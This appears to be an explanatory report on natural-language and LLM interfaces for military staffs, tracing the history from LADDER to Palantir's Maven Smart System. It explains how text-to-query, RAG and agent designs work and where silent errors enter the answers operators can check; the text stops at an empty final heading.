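# Natural-language interfaces for military decision support: what they promise and what operators can verify

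## What a natural-language interface to a military system is

A natural-language interface lets people use a computer system by typing or speaking ordinary sentences and getting replies in the same form. Without one, they have to learn the system's menus and filters or write formal queries, which are questions in a database language that have one exact meaning. Armed forces experimented with natural-language interfaces as early as the 1970s. In the past few years, they have begun adding large language models (LLMs) to the software their staffs use to follow a battle. LLMs are AI models trained on text that produce text, code or database queries in response to a prompt.

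Supporters say staff officers know what they want to find out but are slowed by having to put it in a form the machine accepts, and they expect a natural-language interface to remove that bottleneck. Some critics argue that ordinary language is itself the bottleneck because it is poorly suited to much of what a staff needs to tell a machine or learn from it. Others agree that the interface is convenient but argue that the main constraint is the ability to check its answers.

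This software is a type of decision-support system, which gathers information, analyses it or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. The operator is the analyst, staff officer or commander who asks the question and uses the answer. Operators mostly want situational awareness from the software, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. On a warship, that might be knowing that there is a radar contact thirty miles away, that it is a hostile frigate, and that the frigate will have the ship in missile range within the hour.

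The many operators in a headquarters need to share one view of events. Staffs therefore keep a common operational picture, a shared, map-like display of friendly forces, enemy forces and anything else of interest. Each symbol on the map stands for a database record with a position, a time and, ideally, a source. A natural-language interface gives operators a second way to access those records, so an error in a record will appear both on the map and in the interface's answers.

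### Licklider and LADDER

People have complained that they lack a common language with computers since interactive computing began. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the day. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore further. Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages "may be the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis". People give one another goals and let the listener work out how to reach them, whereas a programmer in 1960 had to specify every step in order. Licklider had also logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by which he meant searching, plotting and converting figures, though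 he admitted that one subject was a poor sample. He thought the military need was the most pressing, since commanders could not be taken away from work to learn to type and might have only ten minutes to decide. He also described a computer-updated wall display on which several people controlling moving vehicles could see the same grid, a forerunner of the common operational picture. People would still set the goals and judge what the machine produced.

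Within twenty years the US Navy had a working prototype for one narrow subject. SRI International, a Californian research institute, built LADDER (Language Access to Distributed Data with Error Recovery) with money from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. A user could type "What is the fastest Dutch merchant ship?" or ask whether any ship within 400 miles of Luanda had a doctor aboard, and LADDER would find the answer in naval databases spread over several computers. *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) described three layers of software between the user and those databases, which meant the user never had to know which machine held what. SRI's researchers had written the grammar by hand around naval categories such as ships and ports, and its coverage was uneven. *Mechanical Intelligence* (Moore, Haas and colleagues, 1979)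 explained that LADDER might accept a question about whom the *Kennedy* was "commanded by" and reject the same question with "owned by". When people outside the laboratory tried the system, they had doubts about it at every stage of a query. SRI responded by having LADDER print an English paraphrase of each database query, to show users how it had interpreted their question. Such a paraphrase can expose a misunderstanding, but it doesn't help if the database holds the wrong position for a ship.

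### Four uses that share one chat window

LADDER looked up facts and did some arithmetic on them. Users can ask a modern chat window for much more, and public discussion often treats four uses as one, even though they differ in how an operator could tell a good result from a bad one.

The use closest to LADDER is querying data, such as asking which tankers are within 250 miles of a port. Such a question has a right answer relative to the database, and a second person who knows the query language can reproduce it. An operator can also ask for a summary of reports, such as what last night's patrols observed near a bridge. Someone can check the summary by reading the reports, but this takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

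When an operator instead asks the interface to recommend a course of action, meaning one worked-out option for what a force could do, the reply depends on guesses about the enemy and on priorities that aren't recorded in any file. Even afterwards, it may be impossible to tell whether another option would have gone better. When the interface tasks machines, the operator's sentence becomes an order, such as one for a drone to fly to a grid square and watch a road. If the interface misreads the sentence, the machine acts on the mistake before anyone has read a reply.

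Hendrix (1982), in *Natural Language Interface*, made much the same distinction after working on LADDER. Hendrix wanted the subject of such an interface to be well bounded, with a limited number of objects and relationships, and wanted the system to be able to determine what was true about it. Concrete things like ships and employees were fairly easy, but human goals, beliefs and plans presented "very serious problems". Hendrix also warned that "garbage accessed is garbage retrieved". Language models can now answer questions about an enemy's plans as fluently as questions about a ship's fuel state. The distinction still matters because no table can settle what an admiral intends in the way that a table of ship positions can settle where the ships are.

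The rest of this report deals mainly with querying and summarising. Recommending and tasking raise problems of authority and the law of war that need separate treatment, so the report discusses them only where they affect whether an operator can check an answer.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written in the first half of 2026 by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute. Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees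 protested. Palantir, an American data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and remains the main contractor. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a formal and lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces, and puts them on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, a figure CSIS takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a person confirms or corrects the label. The operator can then select the target, compare the time, distance and fuel each available aircraft or other weapon would need to reach it, and order the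 strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

An operator can do all of that by clicking. The language model sits in a separate layer, which Palantir sells as its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that list several tools in this layer. Maven Threads works on documents that the user uploads. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and software tools, and Maven Logic lets staff who are not writing code build functions that call a language model. Another feature helps with the slow process of deciding which intelligence can be shared with which ally, and includes a policy library that runs on a language model.

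Of the four uses, Threads mainly serves summarising, while the assistants cover more of them. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and an assistant answered ordinary-language questions about them. In another example, the assistant also recommended next steps. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst used a single window to ask about battlefield conditions, get information and possible courses of action, and move parts of the plan forward. The demonstration illustrated planned features, so it is better evidence of what Palantir was aiming for than of the tools military staffs have today.

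Published accounts disagree somewhat about how much the language model does. CSIS writes cautiously that LLMs "appear to add" conversation in ordinary language and the ability to find patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, goes further, writing that since a language model was added in late 2024, commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists after reviewing damage reports. Klare does not separate the language model's contribution from that of the older software, which already had an algorithm for ranking weapons against a target. Statements about what "Maven" or "AI" did in an operation are therefore weak evidence about the natural-language interface in particular.

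The model in that layer has also changed. At first it was Claude, made by Anthropic, whose models were the first from a leading AI developer to run on classified networks. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. His remarks are reasonable evidence that Maven now uses OpenAI's and xAI's models, but poor evidence of the models' quality, because he is a party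 to the dispute and was passing on other people's impressions.

In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). It included xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, with the people who build each application choosing among them. Sankar was speaking of the Pentagon as a whole, so the list may not match what Maven's users have. If the people who build Maven's applications can also choose among models, two operators could put the same question to two applications and get answers from different models, and a test of one model would be weak evidence about the other.

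### Who uses such systems at the end of 2026

In the United States, Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations in each region, and parts of the intelligence agencies. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, the vendor, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS extrapolated from that rate to estimate roughly 80,000 users a year later. Nobody has published a count to check that estimate against.

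The Marine Corps has gone furthest among the services in opening Maven to everyone. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that an agreement of 1 October 2026 lets all its commands, including the reserves, get accounts on any network they have permission to use. Previously only selected units had access, and only through the military's secret-level network. Use still lags behind availability. The Corps counted about 5,500 Marines on Maven in the month before an August training summit. It has also replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. Reports filed this way become records that other operators will later query or ask a model to summarise.

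NATO has its own version. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* of November 2026 reports that it is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's military operations, and that all 32 member states have access. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, expects little trouble from admirals and generals. He says the resistance comes from officers of his own rank who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

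The Marine and NATO figures do not show how many people type questions to a language model rather than look at the map. Many military staff also use language models that are not connected to an operational system. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil offers commercial chatbots for unclassified work, but one official complained to Vincent that other software could not call its models and that it could not work inside an email inbox. A chatbot with no connection to operational systems can help draft a memo but cannot report where the tankers are.

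Evidence on systems outside the Maven family is thinner and older. Ukraine's forces rely on Delta, a Ukrainian-built system centred on a shared battlefield map. Ukrainian officials have talked mostly about its map, drone video and automatic vehicle recognition, and much less about questions in ordinary language. Britain has access to Maven through NATO, and in September 2025 its government announced a partnership with Palantir that covers military planning and targeting. The main source on Israel is journalism. *The Guardian* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications so that officers could question it, but the report did not establish whether the model had entered service. Reuters found in November 2024 that researchers in China with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted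 Meta's Llama model to answer questions on military subjects. Their academic paper is evidence of research but does not establish that Chinese staffs use the tool.

Performance is the largest gap in the public record. LADDER's developers were unusually open about how their system performed. Moore and colleagues reported on a trial at a Navy research centre and on transcripts from 19 students at the Naval Postgraduate School, and printed dozens of the inputs that the system had failed to handle. In the Navy centre's trial, 23 per cent of queries contained typing errors. Many of the students' questions failed because their workbook described the Pacific database while they were connected to the one for the Atlantic and Mediterranean. The developers estimated that, after repairs, LADDER would handle about 90 per cent of the Navy centre's questions, but this estimate favours the system because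 the same questions had guided the repairs. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has released a comparable record for Maven showing what operators ask it, which model replies, or how often the reply is wrong.

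## How a typed question becomes an answer

A language model has no record of where any unit is today. Before it can answer a question about a current battle, the software around it has to fetch the facts and give them to it as text. If the facts are in a database, the model translates the operator's question into a formal query, which is called text-to-query translation. If they are in documents, a search program finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from those, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Several research groups have published military designs of one kind or the other, and they explain how the systems work in more detail than the public accounts of Maven do.

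### Matching words to a database

Suppose a staff officer in a brigade headquarters types, "Which air-defence units within 50 km have moved since yesterday?" The database behind the chat window has one record for every known unit on either side. Each record has fields for the unit's name, side, role, position, the time it last moved, and the source that reported the move.

The model can't write a usable query until it has the schema, which is the list of record types in the database and the names of their fields. The simplest way to supply the schema is to paste it into the prompt. Molek, Fronteddu and colleagues (2025) did this when they built an interface to a US Army sensor range in New Mexico, where 13 towers carry mostly weather instruments. They printed the full prompt in *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices*. In it, they tell the model that it is an expert in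 the query language and should work in steps, then give it the user's question ("What is the location of tower 4?"), the two record types (sensors and towers) with their fields, and one example of the notation that links a sensor to its tower.

The model then has to match the officer's words to the schema. "Units" is easy, because the database has a record type of that name. "Air-defence" is harder if the role field contains only codes, such as AD-1 for guns, AD-2 for short-range missiles and AD-3 for long-range missiles. "Within 50 km" has no stated centre, so the software may use the officer's own headquarters. The officer also didn't say whose units to look for. "Moved" corresponds to the field for the last movement, but the database's designer chose how far a unit must travel to count as having moved.

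Names in a question add to this work. *An LLM Maturity Model for Reliable and Transparent Text-to-Query*, a 2024 paper, includes a sample request about "Red Force units within the training area Foxtrot-6". The model has to link both "Red Force" and "Foxtrot-6" to records before it can filter anything.

Pham, He and colleagues (2026) describe a civilian case of the same problem in *FlexSQL*. A user asks a patent database for filings in materials science, but no table or column has that name. The subject appears only as the codes MS-01 to MS-09, in one column of one of 48 tables, and several other tables have equally promising names. One of the rival systems they ran missed the right table and returned every patent filed in the quarter, with no outward sign that the answer was wrong (a silent error).

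### The query, the rows and the reply

The model might turn the officer's question into the query below. It is in Cypher, the language of the Neo4j graph database, which stores records as nodes and the relationships between them as links. Molek and colleagues also used Cypher. The units and codes are fictional.

```
1  MATCH (hq:Unit {name: 'HQ 4 Brigade'}), (u:Unit)
2  WHERE u.side = 'hostile'
3    AND u.role IN ['AD-1', 'AD-2', 'AD-3']
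4    AND point.distance(u.position, hq.position) <= 50000
5    AND u.lastMoved >= datetime.truncate('day', datetime() - duration({days: 1}))
6  RETURN u.name, u.role, u.lastMoved, u.source
```

1. Line 1 finds the headquarters' own record, labels it `hq`, and then goes through every unit in the database, labelling each one `u` in turn.
2. Line 2 keeps only hostile units. The officer never typed "hostile", so the model supplied it.
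3. Line 3 keeps units whose role is one of the three air-defence codes.
4. Line 4 keeps units no more than 50,000 metres from the headquarters. The model had to convert the officer's kilometres because, according to Neo4j's *Spatial functions*, the distance function gives metres for ordinary latitude and longitude.
5. Line 5 takes the present moment, goes back one day, and cuts the result down to the start of that day, using a function from Neo4j's *Temporal functions*. It therefore keeps units that have moved since 00:00 yesterday by the database's clock.
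6. Line 6 lists the fields to return for each unit that passed every test.

If the officer asks at 09:00, the database might return these rows:

| Name | Role | Last moved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 12 | AD-2 | Yesterday, 06:40 | Drone video |
| Battery 15 | AD-2 | Yesterday, 22:15 | Radio intercept |
| Battery 31 | AD-3 | Today, 03:05 | Satellite image |

In many designs, the software sends the rows and the original question to a language model again and gives the officer the model's summary instead of this table. Molek and colleagues use a prompt containing little more than the request to summarise, the question and the database's output. For the rows above, the reply could be, "Three hostile air-defence units within 50 km of your headquarters have moved since yesterday: Batteries 12, 15 and 31. The latest was Battery 31, at 03:05 today."

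That reply agrees with the rows, but it leaves out that "yesterday" began at midnight and that the evidence for Battery 15 is a single radio intercept. The rows included some provenance (the record of where a piece of information came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it), but the summary omitted it.

### Finding passages in documents

Formal queries work poorly on manuals, patrol reports and intelligence assessments because these documents don't fit neatly into database fields. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a RAG assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that runs offline and answers analysts' questions from the service's manuals. They tested it on a manual about identifying electronic targets, such as radars and command posts, in reconnaissance images.

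The software has to prepare the manuals in advance. It splits the text into passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and each passage repeats 128 tokens of its neighbour so that a cut is less likely to separate a rule from its context. It also discards duplicates. For diagrams and tables, one program extracts the lettering and a small vision model writes a caption, and the software adds both to the passage with the surrounding text. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers (not one per token), and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database stores each list with the document's title and page number.

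When an analyst asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a list of numbers as well. The software compares the question's list, q, with each passage's list, p, by their cosine similarity:

(q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The score is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software keeps the 20 passages with the highest scores. This search is quick because the passages' numbers already exist. But the embedding model processed each passage without the question, so the comparison can miss fine differences in meaning or an exact technical term. A slower model, the re-ranker, therefore processes the question together with each of the 20 passages and gives each pair a new score. The software drops passages that score below 0.1 and keeps at most five of the rest.

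The system combines those passages with four other parts to form a prompt: standing instructions to stick to the passages and name sources, up to 15 rules drawn from users' feedback, up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation, and the new question with any image attached. A language model running on the same machine then writes the answer with its sources.

An analyst can check an answer against the cited page of the manual. But the model produces citations because its instructions require them, and it can cite the correct page and still paraphrase it wrongly. Dantas and colleagues list as future work automatic checks of whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text. Their pilot tested the assistant on ten questions and did not include analysts working with it.

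The feedback rules can also introduce mistakes. When a user marks an answer down and leaves a comment, the software automatically adds the comment to later prompts. In testing, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the assistant began using them within two turns. A comment that misstated the doctrine would presumably affect later answers in the same way.

RAG works best when the answer is in one or two places, such as the paragraph that gives a radar's frequency. It works poorly for the officer's question about air-defence units. If seven patrol reports each mention a different battery on the move, and each report is a separate passage, a limit of five passages leaves at least two batteries out of what the model receives. The formal query has no such limit because it tests every unit in the database. A RAG summary of "everything reported last night" can therefore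 be less complete than a formal query about last night, although both appear in the same chat window and read equally well.

### What a knowledge graph adds

The officer's query worked only because the model included all three air-defence codes. Software can look up such codes in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "AD-3, is a kind of, air-defence unit". A program can follow these links from a general term to every code under it. Engineers can also keep a knowledge graph in Neo4j, but it holds different information from the officer's database, which records where Battery 31 is. The knowledge graph records what kinds of battery there are and which statements about them make sense together.

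Banerjee (2025) tested a design of this kind in *Simplifying the Complex*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. The system is a conversational front end for military simulators, whose many settings normally take long training to master. It outputs structured data that configures the simulator, so in the previous section's terms it tasks software, but it still has to match words to codes as a query does.

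For the test, Banerjee took 1,000 messages that ships near New Orleans had broadcast about their position and status, and turned them into two versions of dialogue, one plain and one full of maritime jargon. Three language models then had to reconstruct the original data. The messages record a ship's type as a number, but people might call type 31 a "tug", a "towing vessel" or a "ship assist vessel". With plain dialogue, the models made few mistakes about a ship's type or status. With jargon, GPT-3.5-turbo got the ship's type right 24 per cent of the time without the knowledge graph and 73 per cent with it, but Llama 3's accuracy on the ship's status fell from 40 to 38 per cent when it used the graph.

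These models are old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The results still matter because the format was right at least 94 per cent of the time in every condition, even those where the content was mostly wrong. A program that checks only whether each field is present and properly formed would have passed nearly all of the output.

Banerjee's system therefore also uses the graph to check content. It builds a small graph from the model's output and compares it with stored rules, such as the rule that a ship's status should fit its speed. If something is missing or contradictory, the user gets an "anomaly narrative" that names the rule, then corrects the input and tries again until the data passes. This check can catch a moored ship doing 15 knots. It is less able to catch an error that breaks no rule, such as a position that is slightly wrong but still possible. Banerjee found errors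 of about 5 per cent in rounding coordinates, 5 per cent in converting feet to metres, and 10 to 15 per cent in converting dates.

### When the model works as an agent

So far the model has written one query from a schema it received at the start. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests an action, such as a query, and uses the result to choose the next one. For the officer's question, an agent could begin by listing the values in the role field. It might find a fourth code, AD-4, for the radars that guide the missiles, and include it. It could count the matching units before writing the full query, and afterwards look up the reports behind each movement.

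The usual sequence of finding the schema, writing the query and repairing it leaves little room to recover from an early mistake. Repair can fix a syntax error but not the choice of a wrong table. Pham and colleagues therefore built an agent that can list tables, inspect the values in a column, search for a term and run trial queries at any point. It drafts several plans that interpret the question differently, turns each one into a program, and returns to the plan if the error is there. It chooses the answer by majority vote over the results.

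The vote helps only if the plans differ. In the patent example, the user also wanted to know how many "earlier patents" each filing cites, and the database had three tables of citations. A rival system combined all three and overcounted by about a factor of ten. All of its candidate answers combined the tables this way, so voting couldn't correct the error. In one run on 544 questions, Pham and colleagues' own agent produced at least one right answer among its eight candidates for 79 per cent of the questions, but the vote selected a right one for 60 per cent. Agreement among candidates is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, particularly when one model wrote them all.

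Palantir, Maven's main contractor, makes a commercial tool of this kind called *AIP Analyst*. Its documentation uses the example "Which coffee shops are within 10km of Northampton?", which is structured much like the officer's question. The agent tries several search terms to find the right type of record, filters the records by distance from the town, groups the results by chain and writes a summary. It can also query the results of an earlier search, may ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and needs approval before it changes any record. The documentation covers a general product whose features vary between customers, so it is a guide to how such an agent works but not to what Maven's users have.

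Two details of Palantir's tools affect what an operator can check. Palantir's software for building assistants lets the builder specify which types of record the model can reach. If the builder leaves out the table of radar units, the model can't find them, and the operator may not know that the table exists. AIP Analyst doesn't keep the conversation after a session closes, so an officer who wants to show a commander the next morning how an answer came about has to save it first, which can be done by exporting it to PDF.

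Chaining queries also carries early errors into later results. Suppose an agent lists air-defence units but leaves out the AD-3 batteries. It then runs queries to find which of the listed units moved, which of those are within 50 km, and what each has fired at recently. Even if every later query is correct, the results will omit the AD-3 batteries.

### Three published designs

The sensor system and the simulator front end supply the model with the database's vocabulary in different ways. In *Democratizing Data*, Johnson and Nam (2025) built a system at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that turns questions about Marine Corps logistics into SQL, the standard language for databases made up of tables. They took another approach and fine-tuned an open model, meaning they trained it further on examples from the Corps' supply and maintenance data, instead of relying only on a prompt.

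| | Molek and colleagues | Johnson and Nam | Banerjee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Questions about sensors and towers | Questions about supply and maintenance | Setting up a simulator |
| What the model writes | A Cypher query, then a sentence | An SQL query | Structured data for the simulator |
| Where the vocabulary comes from | Schema and one example in the prompt | Further training on Marine Corps data | Knowledge graph and other retrieved sources |
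| Hardware | A laptop | One data-centre graphics processor | Government cloud, or OpenAI's service for one model |

Each approach has drawbacks. A schema in the prompt is easy to update, but small models can mix up the prompt's example with the question. When Molek and colleagues examined the small models' failures, the queries often had the wrong tower number, in many cases the one from the example. Fine-tuning builds the vocabulary into the model, so a change to the database may require new training data, which Johnson and Nam stress must be good and representative. They recommend combining fine-tuning with carefully written prompts. People can read and correct a knowledge graph, but somebody has to keep it current.

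The designs also differ in what they let the user check. Molek and colleagues hide the Cypher query so that soldiers don't need to know the language. An earlier system by Hornsteiner and colleagues shows the user each query and runs it only after approval, which Molek and colleagues regard as a barrier for non-experts. Approval means little from someone who can't read Cypher, but hiding the query also prevents a trained analyst from noticing that a question about tower 3 has become a query about tower 8. Banerjee's front end avoids query code and tells the user in words what seems to be wrong, but only when a stored rule has caught it.

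Molek and colleagues accept an imperfect query as long as the result contains the right fact. An ideal query for the location of tower 4 returned 44 characters of data, while one model's query returned 2,171 characters that included the location. The summarising model usually picked out the relevant part. The system can therefore answer correctly from an imperfect query, but the summary step then does more work that the user can't observe. They tested only seven basic questions, with ten rewordings of each, on a database of only 135 nodes, so it is hard to know how well this would work in a system the size of Maven.

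### Where errors enter

The officer's question can go wrong at several points, and most of the failures produce a reply that looks normal.

| Where | Example | What the officer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A fourth battery moved, but nobody has reported it | A normal reply without that battery |
| Question | The officer meant 50 km from the front line | A normal reply, with a clue if it names the headquarters |
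| Matching words to categories | The model omits code AD-3 | A normal reply without Battery 31 |
| Query logic | The query goes back 24 hours and not to midnight | A normal reply without Battery 12 |
| Running the query | The query contains a misspelt command | An error message, or a second attempt |
| Summary | The model skips a row | A normal reply with one battery too few |

In database research, *TAHOE* (2026) similarly separates syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Software can detect a syntax error by itself and try again, but finding a semantic error takes a known right answer or a human check. *GRIPS* (2026) sorts failures by where they begin: the system may link the question to the wrong field, value or table, write a query that performs the wrong operations, or fail to produce a usable query or answer.

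Mistakes in matching seem to be especially common. *UniQL* (2026) compared many dialects of SQL and found that, for most of them, the largest groups of errors were wrong values or filters and wrong tables or columns. The models tended to write a plausible outline of a query but fill in the wrong details. This is worse for an operator than a faulty outline, because a query with a plausible outline can still run when its details are wrong.

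Some errors come from technical conventions that few staff officers would think to ask about. If Battery 40's record has no entry for its last movement, the test in line 5 of the query returns "null", meaning unknown, instead of true or false. Neo4j's *Working with null* explains that the filter treats anything other than true as false. The query therefore excludes Battery 40, as if it had not moved. The same happens if its position includes a height and the headquarters' position doesn't, because Neo4j returns null for the distance between them.

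Confusing units of measurement can cause the opposite error, returning too many results. In PostGIS's *ST_DWithin*, a comparable function for SQL databases, the distance is in metres for one type of data and in the map's own unit, which may be degrees, for another. A search for military units within 50,000 metres would return every one in the database if the limit were read as 50,000 degrees.

An empty result deserves particular suspicion because, as Molek and colleagues note, it can mean either that the query was wrong or that the database contains no matching records. *SQLens* (2025) describes a query that returned 0 when the right answer was 26. A summarising model could turn the officer's empty result into "No hostile air-defence units within 50 km have moved since yesterday", which a commander might read as good news.

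With RAG, errors can arise when the software misreads a diagram, when splitting the manual into passages separates a rule from its exception, when the search misses the relevant passage or the five-passage limit excludes it, or when the model's wording departs from the text. The manual may also be out of date.

A rough calculation shows how small error rates add up on the database route. Suppose that the records are right for 95 per cent of questions, the matching for 90 per cent, the query logic for 95 per cent and the summary for 97 per cent. The chance that all four are right is then

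0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.79

so about one answer in five has something wrong with it. The four figures are illustrative and do not come from any test. Multiplying them assumes that the steps fail independently, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Real failures probably cluster, because an oddly worded question can upset both the matching and the logic. In that case more than 79 per cent of answers would be right, though never more than 90 per cent, the figure for the weakest step. If failures never coincided, 77 per cent would be right. The calculation also counts every failure as fatal, although a good summary can sometimes rescue a sloppy query. *An LLM Maturity Model for Reliable and Transparent Text-to-Query* suggests a threshold of more than 90 per cent accuracy for specialised systems, but this covers only the writing of the query,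 so a system could pass and still give wrong answers more than a tenth of the time.

In a plain chat window, the officer can't observe any of the four steps directly. The summary is on the screen, but the officer can't check it without the rows. Showing the rows would expose a skipped battery, and showing the source and time of each report would give the officer a reason to doubt a stale record. The matching and the logic are harder to show to someone who doesn't read Cypher, but paraphrasing each query, as LADDER did, is still a sensible solution. An officer who read "hostile units with role AD-1 or AD-2, within 50 km of HQ 4 Brigade, moved since 00:00 yesterday" could notice that the long-range missiles are missing. The software has to derive the paraphrase from the query itself, because a language model working from the officer's question could describe the right query while the database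 runs a wrong one.

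## The case that plain language removes the bottleneck

The argument for natural-language interfaces starts with the questions that staffs can't answer in time. Sensors collect more than analysts can read, the data sit in many separate systems, and each system takes training to use. A commander with a question has to find the right specialist and wait, and may decide not to ask. Supporters expect that if anyone on the staff could query the data in plain language, people would get answers sooner and ask more questions.

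### What slows a staff down

CSIS lists three problems that Maven addresses. The first is volume. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The second problem is that the data came from systems whose formats didn't match, so analysts sometimes had to work from printouts made in different places. The third is that choosing how to strike a target takes information about friendly forces, weapons and civilians, which Maven puts on the same screen as the intelligence.

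Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, halving the time spent gathering data would free 29 minutes of every hour, enough for about 17 times as much analysis. Cukor was recalling rough figures in praise of a programme he had founded, but Licklider's log of his own working hours, decades earlier, showed a similar pattern.

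Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has described the same problem as too many separate tools. In March 2026 he said that targeting used to take "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. In September, Croxton reported, he said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. The ranges suggest that these are estimates. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that he also described Maven spreading into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and said the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks. That spread strengthens the supporters' case, because a supply officer who wants to know how many missiles are left is unlikely to have trained on intelligence software.

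Most of these improvements don't depend on a language model. Computer vision handles much of the volume, and a shared map combines data from the separate systems. That leaves natural language with the last step, where an operator who knows what to look for has to turn it into filters or a formal query. Combining the data may make that step harder, because the operator faces one very large database instead of several small ones.

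### Structured reports and decentralised command

The Marine Corps gave related reasons for adopting the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), the Maven application that replaced its manual situation reports in July 2026. Units used to write these reports as prose, and each headquarters combined the ones it received into a new document. According to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026), this process took up commanders' time, kept information in silos and left the service "data-rich but information-poor". Marines now enter data in set fields, and the software combines figures on personnel, equipment and supplies in a dashboard.

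ODIN is awkward evidence for plain language, though, because it takes plain language out of the reports. Writing and merging prose had slowed the Marines down. In its announcement, the Corps promises commanders a dashboard and doesn't mention asking questions in ordinary words. A supporter could reply that a natural-language interface needs structured records, since a formal query over them returns more complete results than a search through prose reports. Staff would then report in fixed fields and ask questions in ordinary sentences. That seems sensible for anything that fits in a field, such as the number of working vehicles.

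Another argument is that plain-language tools help lower-level units make their own decisions. Many Western armed forces teach mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and the units below choose how to reach it. This works only if those units understand their situation well enough. Delaporte (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, argues that a unit can act more effectively within its commander's intent if it can query large databases in ordinary language and quickly generate options. Delaporte expects this to matter most when jamming makes central control difficult. The article links the benefit to US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the idea that whoever completes this cycle faster has the advantage.

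The argument is plausible, but Delaporte supports it with a Palantir demonstration and offers no measurements. It also has a practical weakness, because jamming that cuts a unit off from headquarters can cut it off from the language model and the databases too, unless the unit carries both. The laptop interface for the sensor range in New Mexico suggests that small versions are feasible. But *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon research official James Mazol was still asking at a conference in September 2026 how to get computing power to troops in the field.

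Better access to data can also centralise command. The Marine Corps lists "vertical transparency" among ODIN's benefits, and a general who can look up every company's fuel state may be more tempted to direct those companies personally. Whether the tools decentralise command therefore depends a good deal on how senior officers use them.

### Three claims and what would count as success

The supporters' case combines claims about communication, comprehension and trust, and an interface could succeed at one while failing at another.

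The communication claim is that anyone can ask. It would be true if staff with no training in writing queries got right answers about as often as a specialist using formal queries, and got them sooner, counting the wait for the specialist. Researchers would have to score finished tasks, including failed attempts and rewordings, because one well-translated question may not complete the job. Supporters also rightly point out that an interface less accurate than a specialist could still help with questions that nobody would otherwise ask, provided that the officer treats its answers with suitable caution.

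The comprehension claim is that a reply in sentences is easier to grasp than raw data. Researchers could test it by giving one group of officers the interface's reply and another group the table and the map, then taking everything away and asking what is where and what is likely to happen next. The claim would hold if the first group answered more accurately, or equally accurately after less reading. It wouldn't be enough for officers to say the reply was clear, because a summary can be clear and still leave out an enemy battery.

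The trust claim is that operators can learn when to rely on the system by questioning it and asking for its reasons. Success would mean calibrated trust, with operators accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones more reliably than they did with the older tools. Greater trust alone wouldn't count, since operators might just be accepting more wrong answers.

### English against SQL in the 1980s

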